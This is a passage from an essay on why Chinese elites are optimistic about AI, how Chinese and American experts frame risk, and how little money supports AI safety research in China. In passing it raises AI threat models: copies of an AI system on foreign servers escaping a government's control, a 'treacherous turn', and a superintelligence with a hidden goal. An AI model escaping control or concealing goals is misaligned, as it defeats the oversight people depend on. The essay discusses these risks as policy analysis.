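Recent history explains Chinese optimism about AI at least as well as philosophy does. Tse, whose parents were born around the 1960s, says that in their lifetime China's income per person grew more than 140 times and extreme poverty fell from about 88 per cent in the early 1980s to almost nothing. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* points to a state television series on how nine countries became great powers, and to films in which science and organised effort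 save humanity from extinction. If growth rather than philosophy is the reason, the optimism should fade when growth slows.

Kuo's article also gives a political reason, from the writer Afra Wang. The authorities can cut off a city's electricity or take people's phones, so it is hard to persuade the Party that something inside a computer could threaten it. But the government locked down whole cities during the pandemic and still could not stop a more contagious variant from spreading, and it gave up in December 2022. Copies of an AI system on servers in other countries would be beyond its control from the start.

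### Shared worries, different framing

Tse comes closest to saying that experts in the two countries agree and differ mostly in how they express their views. He says Chinese companies and officials talk far less about AGI timelines or a finish line, and think they can increase safety and capability together. He cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said that nobody can accelerate with confidence without working brakes. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, concluded that researchers in both countries were grappling with the same concerns, including loss of control and alignment, and called the differences "comparatively subtle".

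This is a good description of the scientists who agreed on shared red lines. But the organisers had invited them to a meeting about extreme risks, so they were not a representative sample of Chinese opinion. Tse's organisation exists to bring the two sides together, so he knows the people most likely to agree.

Some of the framing is also about power. CISS, Fu Ying's centre, argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. China's phrase, "AI safety is a global public good", implies that a few countries should not monopolise the rules. Scientists who agree about the treacherous turn could still disagree about which countries should inspect each other's laboratories.

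### Who pays for safety research

A ChinaTalk essay argues that a lack of money, rather than a lack of belief, is the main thing holding back AI safety in China. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. The essay estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety and expects more than $1 billion next year. It describes independent safety work in China as having "basically no money".

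China has 539 billionaires, and one or two of them could fund a whole research field. But companies gave 77 per cent of Chinese donations in 2023, whereas individuals gave most of the American total. More than 60 per cent of the Chinese money went to health and education. The Charity Law of 2016 places charity work under the Party's leadership, which makes unusual causes risky to fund.

Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. A second law from 2016 puts foreign nonprofits under the supervision of the public-security authorities and requires them to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. Many Chinese nonprofits that had raised 80 to 90 per cent of their money abroad later raised about the same share at home.

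Graduates in Beijing who worry about AI can look for an underfunded doctoral place or one of a handful of jobs. The essayist met talented people there who would have liked to work on safety full-time, and says that in China it is "more of a hobby". The Association that represents China abroad has no budget or staff of its own. State-backed institutions do most of the safety work, usually alongside other tasks. Zhou Bowen's laboratory builds its own models and produces about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database of Chinese frontier safety research, and Zhou also chairs the working group that drafts national AI safety standards.

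Some private money for AI safety in China comes from companies paying for help with compliance. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, more than 6,000 companies are on the government's approved list, and vendors offer to help others get on it. The vendors' customers pay for whatever the regulator checks, which is unlikely to include whether a superintelligence has a hidden goal.

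Western funding is also biased, since donors who fear extinction tend to hire people who fear it too. But it also pays researchers to spend years criticizing one another's proposals. A researcher in China who wanted to spend a year looking for flaws in the AI-45° Law or the symbiosis principles would struggle to find an employer outside institutions like those where Zhou and Zeng work.
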